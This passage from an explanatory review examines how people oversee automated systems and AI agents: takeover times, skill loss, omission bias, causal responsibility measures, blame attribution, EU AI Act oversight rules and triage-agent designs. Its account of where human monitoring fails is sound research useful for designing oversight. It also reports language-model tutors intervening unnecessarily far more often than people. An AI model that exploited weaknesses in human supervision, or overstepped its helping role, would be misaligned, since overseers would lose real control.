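Newer experiments support the comparison between trust and self-confidence. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), people managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and could decide when to use an automated aid. They used it more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence, and also when they felt that the workload was high. A tired supervisor may therefore leave a decision with an agent they don't particularly trust.

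#### Giving a machine's opinion the wrong weight

Trust and self-confidence are a poor guide if people misjudge the machine or themselves. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to pick out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. On their own, the students were right about 81 per cent of the time. Half then got advice from an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half from one that was right 70 per cent.

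The figures below convert the students' sensitivity (*d′*) into accuracy, assuming that they favoured neither answer.

| | No feedback | Feedback after each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 81% | 81% |
| With the aid that was right 90% of the time | 84% | 89% |
| With the aid that was right 70% of the time | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the good aid did not do significantly better than people working alone, although they could have reached 90 per cent by always following its advice. Students with the poor aid did worse than they would have by ignoring it. If the aid's mistakes were independent of theirs, they could have gained a little by using it only when they were nearly undecided, so they apparently gave it too much weight.

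The ratings only partly fit the theory. Students trusted the good aid about as much as they trusted themselves, when they should have trusted it more. They trusted the poor aid less than themselves but followed some of its advice anyway. Their self-confidence did not predict how much they relied on either aid. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect, but did not test, that people treat the aid as a teammate and so feel they should both listen to it and contribute something themselves. Patton thinks that individual differences explain the result, and that comparing trust with self-confidence is still useful, though imperfect.

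The experiment shows that someone who intervenes in a good system's decisions can easily make them worse. But the aid only gave advice and the students had to answer every time, so they never had to interrupt a machine that was about to act.

### How long it takes to take over

The best measurements of taking over from a machine come from automated driving. A driver has to notice the warning, work out what is happening, choose a response, get their hands and feet back to the controls, and then steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to intervene after a warning or a hazard, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

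Within studies, several things made a difference:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver has more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver has already taken over once before | 1.00 second faster |
| Car asks the driver to take over, instead of giving no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
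| Request includes a sound, instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster (few studies) |

Drivers given more time took longer, so these figures partly reflect how long people chose to take. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They could presumably have reacted much faster in an emergency.

The overall average is also a poor basis for a deadline. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the same analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions involve these unusually slow drivers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they did it.

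A driver who has touched the brake may not yet understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and counted a takeover as complete at the first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but some researchers found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that. In the ten studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time was on average 6 seconds longer than the 2.65 seconds drivers took to make their first input.

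Drivers might do better with more than 8.65 seconds, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended time was the longest one the researchers had tried, or longer. But if the request comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

These takeover times apply only loosely to other kinds of supervision. A driver resumes a familiar task on a road they can see. The firefighting supervisor can claim a decision with a click, much as a driver touches the brake, but then has to weigh the victim's chances against the crew's. In most of the driving experiments, people also received a request to take over, whereas supervisors get no request for decisions the robot wrongly keeps.

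The estimate from industrial plants is much longer. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) writes that operators who ran a process by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no such preparation and has very little information to act on. They can act at once with a high chance of error (*P*), or check first and accept a higher cost of delay (*c*). Ambulance nurses in the triage simulation also described this time pressure.

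People sometimes step in too late through no fault of their own. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) counts late notification and too little time to react as failures of the process, separate from human failings such as fatigue. If a robot acts ten seconds after a message that takes fifteen to read, even an ideal supervisor will respond too late.

### Losing the skill to do better

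The case for stepping in also depends on the person staying good at the work. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines this, because physical skills deteriorate without use and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may therefore be inexperienced. If the process behaves strangely when they take over, they may not know whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own action. They also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

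This can turn a justified intervention into a mistake. With the robot that is wrong in 10 of every 100 rescues, a practised supervisor who is wrong in only 5 would be right in about 68 per cent of their disagreements, and should usually overrule it unless the delay would be harmful. If years of watching raised the supervisor's error rate to 20 in 100, they would be right in only 31 per cent of disagreements and should usually hold back. Holding back would deprive them of practice, and their skills would probably decline further.

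Operators do sometimes take control back. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose operators ran the process by hand at night unless managers stayed on site. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. An operator who knows they can take over has a more satisfying job than one who is responsible for a process they can no longer run.

Bainbridge's argument is about industrial plants, and she did not measure how quickly skills decline. It applies to AI agents if supervisors need to do the work to stay competent at it, which seems likely for programming and plausible for command decisions. The firefighting experiment was far too short to test whether they do. Dynamic task allocation should help somewhat, since people still make the decisions that the agent hands over. But they no longer make the routine decisions, which may be how they learned to make the difficult ones.

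### The pull of doing nothing

People may leave a decision to the agent even when they believe that the agent is probably wrong and that they have the time and skill to do better. Psychologists and economists have found two tendencies that could explain this. People favour whatever happens by default, and they judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than harm they allow by not acting.

In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. People chose an option more often when the question presented it as the existing arrangement. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a vaccine that would prevent a deadly disease but would kill a few children. Many people were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine would kill fewer children than the disease.

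We can add this second tendency to the comparison of expected harms by giving extra weight, *w*, to harm that the person causes by stepping in. If we ignore delay, a person who disagrees with the agent about a choice between two options will then overrule it only if

*A* > *w* × *P*.

Suppose *w* is 2, and the supervisor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the robot is wrong and a 40 per cent chance that they are wrong themselves. Overruling the robot would reduce the expected harm, but the risk of doing so counts double in the supervisor's mind. It feels like 80 against 60, so they leave the decision alone. They would step in only if they were at least two-thirds sure that the robot was wrong.

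With the firefighting robot, both tendencies favour inaction, because the robot goes ahead unless the supervisor takes over the decision. The supervisor may feel less responsible for the crew's death if the robot sent the crew in than if the supervisor intervened and did so.

When an agent asks for approval, doing nothing stops it. The two tendencies should therefore make people more cautious about approving, yet Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. Most of them probably hadn't noticed the danger, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who do notice it. A programmer who has approved fifty commands in a row may also feel that approving the next one is the default and refusing it is the intervention.

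Favouring the default can be reasonable. A supervisor may assume that the fire service had good reasons for setting the robot's threshold at 5.0, and may treat the robot's decision to keep a case as evidence that the robot can handle it. People may judge a supervisor's inaction more harshly than a bystander's, since stepping in is part of the supervisor's job. That would weaken the tendency to excuse harm caused by not acting.

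The experiments on vaccines and investments did not involve supervising machines, so applying them to AI is an inference. Patton reviews more closely related research, in which people who could choose among several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it, though those with seven hours of training switched more often. Staying with one level could reflect a preference for the current setting, or it could mean that switching takes mental effort until people have practised it.

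A person may also lack the courage to stop a system, or may not believe they have the authority to do so. Chiodo and colleagues consider this a particular risk when someone can only let the system proceed or halt it. They classify possible failures but do not estimate how often this one occurs.

### Were the human tutors too restrained?

Delaying or not intervening is not always a fault. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models given the same opportunities to step in. A small language model played a student solving brain teasers. The tutor, either a person or another language model, saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and after each piece could either wait or send one message to help. Twenty-five people did this for six problems each, and four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, did it on the same set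 of 30 problems.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 74% | 94% |
| Intervened when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |
| Average share of the reasoning seen before intervening | 74% | 24% |
| Interventions that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

The student would have solved only 6 of the 30 problems without help. If tutors saw all the problems about equally often, people stepped in on roughly 83 per cent of the problems that the student would have failed, and the models on nearly all of them. But people also stepped in about half as often as the models on problems that the student would have solved (false alarms).

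Another part of the experiment suggests why. When the models could see all the student's reasoning and whether the answer was right, they never interrupted on problems that the student would have solved. Without this information, they had stepped in early, whereas people waited to see how the reasoning turned out. A separate group of 25 people who read all the reasoning first still intervened on 40 per cent of the problems that the student solved, but some of their messages were praise, and others pointed out a flawed step on the way to a correct answer.

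Whether people were too restrained depends on what the help was for. If the student only needs the right answer, people's failure to step in on about one in six of the problems it would get wrong looks like a fault. Across brain teasers, mathematics and debugging, the models' help turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5 per cent of the cases where they intervened, and a right one into a wrong one in only 5.4 per cent. If the student is supposed to learn, restraint is easier to defend. The models' help did not reliably improve the student's performance on related problems, and Teo and colleagues suspect that it was too specific to the original one. But the study compared people with models only on when and how they helped, so we can't tell whether the human hints taught the student more. The student was also a language model, which may not learn from a hint as a person would.

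These tutors lost almost nothing by waiting, because the student's reasoning appeared only when they asked for more, and they could still comment at the end. A firefighting supervisor who waits as long may find that the crew is already inside. Stepping in was also unusually easy for the tutors because helping was their only task, nobody was hurrying them, and the student needed help with four problems out of five. It is not surprising that they intervened far more often than the firefighting supervisors did.

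## Feeling responsible, being held responsible and making a difference

When nobody takes back a decision that a person should have made, the supervisor may feel responsible for it, other people or the law may hold them responsible, and they may or may not have made a difference to what happened. These usually go together, but any one can be high while another is low.

Suppose the firefighting robot sends a crew into a building and the crew is hurt. A supervisor whose override button was broken made no difference, but the fire service may still discipline them because watching the robot was their job. A supervisor who claimed the decision and made the best possible choice may feel guilty for years, although nobody blames them. A third supervisor might have made a large difference by distracting the crew with a careless radio call, but feel no guilt because they never found out.

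*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties for which a person has to answer, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. An employer can create role responsibility with a job description, but causal responsibility depends on what the person knows, what the machine does and whether the person's actions change the result.

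### Measuring the difference a person makes

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility with entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If an event has several possible results with probabilities *p*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* be the system's recommendation and *X* the person's final choice. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the choice for someone who knows nothing about the case, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the recommendation. The person's causal share is then

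share = *H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*).

The share ranges from 0, when the person always follows the recommendation and knowing it removes all uncertainty about their choice, to 1, when their choices are unrelated to the recommendation and knowing it removes none.

Take a robot that recommends sending a crew in half the time and holding it back the other half. The supervisor follows the recommendation except in 3 per cent of cases, picked at random. The final choices still split evenly, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the choice is 97 per cent predictable, so

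*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −(0.97 × log₂ 0.97 + 0.03 × log₂ 0.03) = 0.043 + 0.152 ≈ 0.19.

The share is therefore about 0.19, even though the supervisor changed only 3 decisions in 100. It would be 0.47 at an override rate of 10 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent, then fall again at higher rates. A supervisor who did the opposite of every recommendation would have a share of 0, because their choices would be perfectly predictable from the robot's.

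That last result shows that the share measures how unpredictable a person's choices are to someone who knows what the machine recommended, not whether the person improved anything. The random overrides in the example are worthless, but a supervisor who overrode the robot only in the 3 per cent of cases where it was wrong would have the same share, as long as its errors were spread evenly over the two recommendations. A supervisor who studied every case carefully and always agreed would have a share of 0, and so would one who accepted every recommendation without looking at the case.

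The general version of the formula takes account of everything the machine has measured and worked out, as well as its recommendation. In dynamic task allocation, this means that a commander's share can be 0 even when the robot has handed over the decision. This happens if the commander learns about the fire only from the robot's readings and applies a consistent rule to them, because anyone with the same readings could then predict the decision. A share of 0 may be right, since a commander with no independent information depends heavily on the robot, but many people would say that the commander made the decision.

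Douer and Meyer designed the measure to compare systems before anyone uses them, so it is an average over many future cases and can't determine how responsible someone was for a particular death. It also assumes that people and machines do not change over time, which makes it less suitable for a supervisor who is still learning or is losing interest.

Subject to these limits, the model makes predictions for a person who combines their own judgement with the machine's in the best possible way. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling two kinds of case apart (as measured by *d′*), the person's share should fall below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, the share should be close to 0. The share rises again if the machine's designers had different priorities from the person using it, because the person then has good reason to disregard some recommendations,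 even from a very accurate machine.

The model also gives the same share of responsibility to a person who must approve each action and a person who can only veto it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between these arrangements is not always as large as people think. But their model leaves out time, and it assumes that people choose what is best whether that means acting or doing nothing. The two arrangements would differ if people tended to stick with the default, or if a robot acted before its supervisor had finished reading.

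### Do people know how much they contribute?

To test the model, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to play quality inspectors in a factory. The students accepted or rejected rectangles according to their length. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified each item. Without this help, half the students could be right only about 69 per cent of the time, while the others, whose items overlapped less, could be right about 87 per cent of the time. Every student worked with both a more accurate and a less accurate system.

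The students then rated how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer reversed the scoring of some answers so that a higher score meant a larger contribution by the student.

| Student's own ability | System's ability | Predicted share | Actual share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
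| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap is in the second row, where students with poor ability used a good system. If both recommendations are about equally common, a share of 12 per cent corresponds to overriding about one recommendation in sixty, and 46 per cent to about one in ten. The students made more of a difference than they should have, and the extra overrides did harm. Their combined sensitivity was lower than the system's own, which corresponds to being right roughly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent if they had copied the light.

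A second experiment with 30 students repeated this result, with a share of 43 per cent instead of the predicted 12. These students also used an equally sensitive system that hardly ever missed a defect but flagged 65 per cent of the sound items. With that system, their share rose to 85 per cent and their felt contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2. They correctly recognised that a red light from this system was only weak evidence of a defect.

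Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the students' average felt contribution closely followed their average actual share (a correlation of 0.94). This suggests that people have a fair idea of how much they contribute, although six averages are not many. But in both experiments, the students' opinion of the system explained more of their felt contribution than their actual share did. They may have reasoned that a good system leaves little for a person to do, which was true here. If so, someone who wrongly believed that a system was good could underestimate how much depended on them.

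The questions were also about contribution, and a person can think they contributed little and still feel guilty. One further question, about whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process", came closer to blame. Students with poor ability gave an average rating of 4.3 on this question for the good system, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge themselves and others similarly, but they first put the two sets of ratings on a common scale, which removes any difference in overall level. The raw ratings suggest that the students thought a person could remain responsible for work that a machine had mostly done, though comparing answers to different questions is risky.

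### Choices that make people feel responsible

In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues studied moral responsibility directly. The 274 participants in the analysis watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in trouble, for example in bad weather. For each video, they had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. If one of the six actions was right, the AI never removed it.

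Participants with a single available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. It rose only when a single action was left, because overseers could then go wrong only by rejecting the correct action or running out of time. Cutting the options from six to two did not help, which is more surprising. Faas and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, because the only restriction that made the drone safer also made its overseers feel less responsible. They also found that designers can remove useless options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains.

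That second finding is less reassuring because the last video ended in a crash whatever participants did, so that everyone would experience at least one. Those who could choose between two buttons still felt more responsible afterwards than those who had no choice. A company could exploit this by offering its overseers choices that do nothing, which Faas and colleagues warn against.

The difference in felt responsibility may also have another cause. People with several options made more mistakes in the first nine videos, so they probably had more crashes to feel responsible for. It is also unclear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. Faas and colleagues report in their results that ratings of the AI's responsibility differed between people with one option and people with six, but they do not mention this difference in their abstract. Ratings of the responsibility of the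 AI's developer did not differ.

#### The sense of agency

Psychologists have studied a more basic feeling, the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People may not be able to report it accurately, so researchers often measure it indirectly. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a typical experiment, in which a participant watches a clock hand, presses a key and hears a tone a quarter of a second later. The participant then reports where the hand was at the press or at the tone. People place the two events closer together than they were, an effect called intentional binding. The effect disappears when the movement is involuntary. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) adds that after involuntary movements people judge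 the interval to be longer than it was.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this method to people supervising an aircraft with different autopilot settings. The more the autopilot did, the weaker people's sense of agency became, and the binding measure was related to their own reports of control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) describes this as pioneering evidence that automation harms the sense of agency.

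Wen and colleagues note that binding agrees with people's own reports of agency in some studies but not in others, and that it may partly reflect how people perceive cause and effect. Experimenters usually measure it over less than a second, whereas a rescue decision unfolds over minutes. Nobody has shown that a supervisor's sense of agency over such a decision works the same way.

A lack of choice seems to weaken the sense of agency too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options, weaker with fewer and weakest with only one. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people's feeling of responsibility hardly changed until they had only one option left. People may judge responsibility by whether they could have done otherwise at all, which requires only two options.

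The same review reports that people have a weaker sense of agency when they give or follow orders than when they choose freely. If delegating to a machine works like giving an order, supervisors could feel less in control both when they hand decisions to an agent and when they merely carry out its recommendations. But the experiment involved people coercing other people, which is very different from clicking a button to let a robot proceed.

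*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) discusses a proposal that operators fail to retake control of a faulty system partly because they have lost their sense of agency over it. This is plausible, but such operators also tend to know less about the state of the system and to be out of practice, and either could explain the failure. To test the proposal, an experiment would have to change people's sense of agency without changing their knowledge or skill.

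### Checking what a robot has already checked

A person can feel fully responsible and still contribute less than they would alone. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and students moved a small window over them with the mouse to see each part clearly, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long.

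Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five on the last 80. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

Cymek and colleagues had expected the second group to show social loafing, the reduced effort people sometimes make when they share a task. But both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image and spent about the same time on it. They also gave similar ratings for how hard they had tried, how well they had done and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues infer that students in the robot's team looked at the boards with less mental effort. This is their explanation for the result, as they didn't measure mental effort.

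Complacency and the rarity of defects explain the result at least as well as social loafing does. The students working with the robot had just seen it perform perfectly on 240 boards, and that kind of steady record makes people complacent. Unmarked defects were also very rare for them, whereas the students working alone had already seen 72. People miss more of what is rare, whether or not they have a teammate. A third group, checking boards with equally rare defects but no robot, would help to separate these explanations from social loafing.

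The difference itself is also uncertain. Its *p*-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. That choice is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06.

If the effect is real, it weakens the second check but doesn't make it useless. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. Assuming that the students left its correct marks in place, the team found about 98 per cent of all defects, compared with 80 per cent for students working alone, so a factory would be right to prefer the team. But the students' time on the task and their sincere feeling of responsibility are not evidence that the second check was as good as an independent one.

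A similar problem limits what we can conclude from supervisors' sense of responsibility in the firefighting experiment. Those who saw potential consequences took back more decisions, but there was no clear evidence that they felt more responsible for them.

### Who gets the blame?

Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on how other people assign responsibility. In one, people assigned more responsibility to the human when the human worked with an AI. In the other, they held the human less responsible the more the AI did.

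Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications. One member was always a person, and the other was either a colleague or an AI system. In some versions participants imagined being the person, and in others they judged an employee. Nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for the person.

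| Who participants judged | The team's mistake | Paired with AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| An employee | Falsified finances | about 65 | 51.4 |
| An employee | Misnumbered files | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Themselves | Loans that clients could not afford | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| An employee | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Themselves | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 |

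Participants assigned the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the person was paired with an AI, whether the mistake was serious or trivial. People also took more of the blame themselves, despite the usual temptation to pass it on. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous, bound by its instructions and its place in the organisation. In the experiment that tested this explanation, perceived autonomy accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit.

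The scale probably contributed to the result, because participants had to divide all the responsibility between the person and the other team member. Some may have thought it made no sense to hold a computer program responsible for anything. Participants also could not blame the bank's managers or the AI's developer, who might have been their first choice.

The second study is *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026). Three hundred people read about a legal recommendation that had gone wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first version of the case, the AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that a human reviewer could examine and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors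 before confirming the result.

| Responsibility (1 to 7) | AI organises documents | AI recommends | AI does most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI system | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

These findings are compatible because the two studies varied different things. Nyilasy and colleagues changed who the person's partner was and kept the work the same, while Liu and Li changed how much of the work an AI partner did. Suppose people would give an employee 50 points of blame for a mistake made with a colleague who did half the work, and 60 if that partner were an AI. If the partner did nearly all the work, those figures might fall to 30 and 40. The employee would still get more blame when working with an AI than with a colleague, but less in either case for doing less of the work. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has run an experiment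 that varies both the partner and the division of work.

Liu and Li's results also don't show why the reviewer's responsibility fell. As the AI did more, the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to step in, and any of these changes could be the cause. If the cause is the loss of authority, an overseer who keeps full power to reject an AI's work might be blamed just as much no matter how much of the work the AI does. Liu and Li also could not establish why eighteen people dropped out of the sample, or whether those people had already read one of the stories.

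In the third version, the reviewer did little more than look for procedural errors but still scored 3.87 for responsibility, close to the middle of the scale. Between the first version and the third, the AI's score rose by 2.77 points, while the reviewer's fell by only 1.69. When participants could rate the two separately, they did not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide.

### Blame for what an overseer could not control

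The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that human overseers can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where the operators had to make sense of a highly automated system as it was failing.

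This is unfair to operators, and Chiodo and colleagues point out that it can also let a faulty system stay in use, because a human takes the blame for its failures. If an investigation ends with "operator error", nobody has a reason to repair the machine. Employers also have less reason to give overseers enough time, training and authority if the overseers will bear the consequences anyway.

The experiments on blame partly support Elish. They suggest that people readily hold a human responsible for a mistake made jointly with an AI, even if the human's role was minor. But people gave the reviewer less responsibility when the AI did most of the work, so they took some account of the lack of control. The participants were also members of the public reading a short story. A court, an employer or an accident investigator might judge differently, because they may know more about what the operator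 could have done or have their own reasons to blame the operator.

#### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used to choose job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 puts the main duty on the companies that provide these systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation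 using a high-risk system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Providers need to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

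Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do. It sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, so a provider could supply clear information and a working stop button, and overseers could still miss most of the system's mistakes. Warning people about automation bias does not guarantee that they will resist it.

Chiodo and colleagues think the Act takes too simple a view of human involvement. They distinguish three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. The planner might propose one route for the driver to accept or reject, let the driver choose from several, or consult the driver throughout about when to travel, where to stop and what to avoid. The driver has the most influence in the last arrangement, and also learns something about how the planner works from its questions. But it is then harder to tell whether the driver or the planner was responsible for a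 bad route. If the driver merely accepts a single proposal, we know exactly what they did, but they had little chance to do better.

Dynamic task allocation faces the same problem. When decisions pass back and forth between a supervisor and a robot, each decision may depend on several earlier ones. A log of who decided what would help, but it could not show how much the robot's earlier choices had limited the supervisor's options.

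#### When an overseer is really responsible

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, which can also be used to tell a responsible overseer from a scapegoat. The overseer needs causal power (the power to change what happens), knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. How much of each is enough depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone using an AI tool that assesses university applications may need only to be able to disregard its recommendations and report problems to its supplier. Overseers can be ignorant of a great deal as long as they know enough to prevent harm.

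Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are together sufficient for moral responsibility. An effective overseer is therefore morally responsible and also has the right intentions. A saboteur who meets all three conditions is responsible but not effective, because their intentions are wrong. A well-meaning person with a broken stop button is neither responsible nor effective, because they lack the power to intervene, and it would be a mistake to blame them.

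The condition of self-control has the most far-reaching consequences. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer fails this condition if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person can't help daydreaming. An employer who designs such a job could not put all the blame on the person who stopped paying attention. Because people's attention reliably declines when they have little to do, this would excuse many real overseers, at least in part.

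It could also excuse too many people. If a supervisor skips the training and therefore doesn't recognise that the robot has misjudged a rescue, they lack the necessary knowledge, but most people would still blame them. Philosophers commonly reply that the supervisor is responsible for choosing to skip the training, and through that choice for what followed. The same reasoning applies to the organisation. If it knew that its supervisors could not stay attentive and left the arrangement unchanged, it is responsible for that choice.

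Causal power also differs from the causal share that Douer and Meyer measure. A supervisor with a working override who rightly agrees with every decision has full causal power and a causal share of 0. We would normally call this supervisor responsible, because they could have stopped the robot and had good reasons not to.

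## Whether people prefer taking part to supervising

An overseer who has the power, knowledge and intentions to do the job may still dislike doing it. In the firefighting experiment, more people preferred the cautious robot than preferred the more autonomous one, and Verhagen and colleagues concluded that people want to be involved in decisions. If they are right, supervisors might be more content, and perhaps more attentive, with a robot that regularly gave them decisions to make. Evidence from other work is mixed. People usually say they want a part in decisions, and they dislike watching a machine they can't influence, but they also readily accept a machine's instructions and switch off checks that interrupt them.

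### Advising, sharing and watching in a hospital

The triage simulation by van der Waa and colleagues compared three ways of working with an agent. The paper describes its participants most fully as seven health professionals, four who had done triage as volunteers and three who worked in a hospital, though in one place it calls them ambulance nurses. They first worked alone, assigning sixteen patients to care, and then assigned sixteen more with each of three agents.

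The first agent gave advice and survival statistics, and the expert made every decision. The second agent divided the patients between itself and the expert, who could change the allocation. The third agent made every decision, and the expert could only watch and ask for explanations.

The second and third agents used the same scoring rule. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The agents then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of four characteristics (age, profession, gender and family situation), depending on the priorities the expert had given in a questionnaire. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and those with 1.5 to 2.5 went to a ward. A patient with average symptoms could therefore get an intensive care bed if two characteristics counted in their favour and the expert gave no weight to the others. When two patients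 had the same score and only one bed was free, the second agent left both to the expert, while the third gave the bed to whichever patient came first.

Five of the seven experts ranked the advising agent first, mainly because it left them in complete control. This count is uncertain, because the paper also states that all seven preferred it and, in another passage, that three did and two wanted to combine it with the second agent. Six ranked the autonomous agent last, and the seventh favoured it only if people could overrule it. Four were interested in the second agent, especially if it became "more mature".

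These rankings only partly support the claim that people like sharing decisions. The experts preferred sharing to watching, but most of them liked making all the decisions themselves best. Van der Waa and colleagues observed that the experts wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when they had too much to do.

Five experts found it hard to keep an overview when sharing the work with the second agent, because its decisions affected theirs. If it filled the last intensive care bed, the expert's next patient couldn't have one, so these experts felt they had to monitor the agent's patients as well as their own. The other two trusted the agent to follow their priorities and said they had more time for their own patients. One expert deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner.

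All the experts were uncomfortable with the third agent. "I do not feel part of a team," one said. Another found that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. But the experts couldn't overrule this agent, which they stressed as a source of their discomfort. The supervisor of the firefighting robot, by contrast, can claim any decision. The experts may have been bothered more by their lack of power than by supervising.

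The order could also have influenced participants, since everyone used the advising agent first and the autonomous one last. Their sense of control with the advising agent was partly mistaken. Many changed their decision when the advice differed from their own view. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise.

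#### A second triage experiment

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 21 people from outside medicine. Everyone first worked alone, then used the three designs in random order, which removes the problem of a fixed sequence. In the shared design, participants chose which patients to give to the agent. They again could not influence the autonomous agent once it had started.

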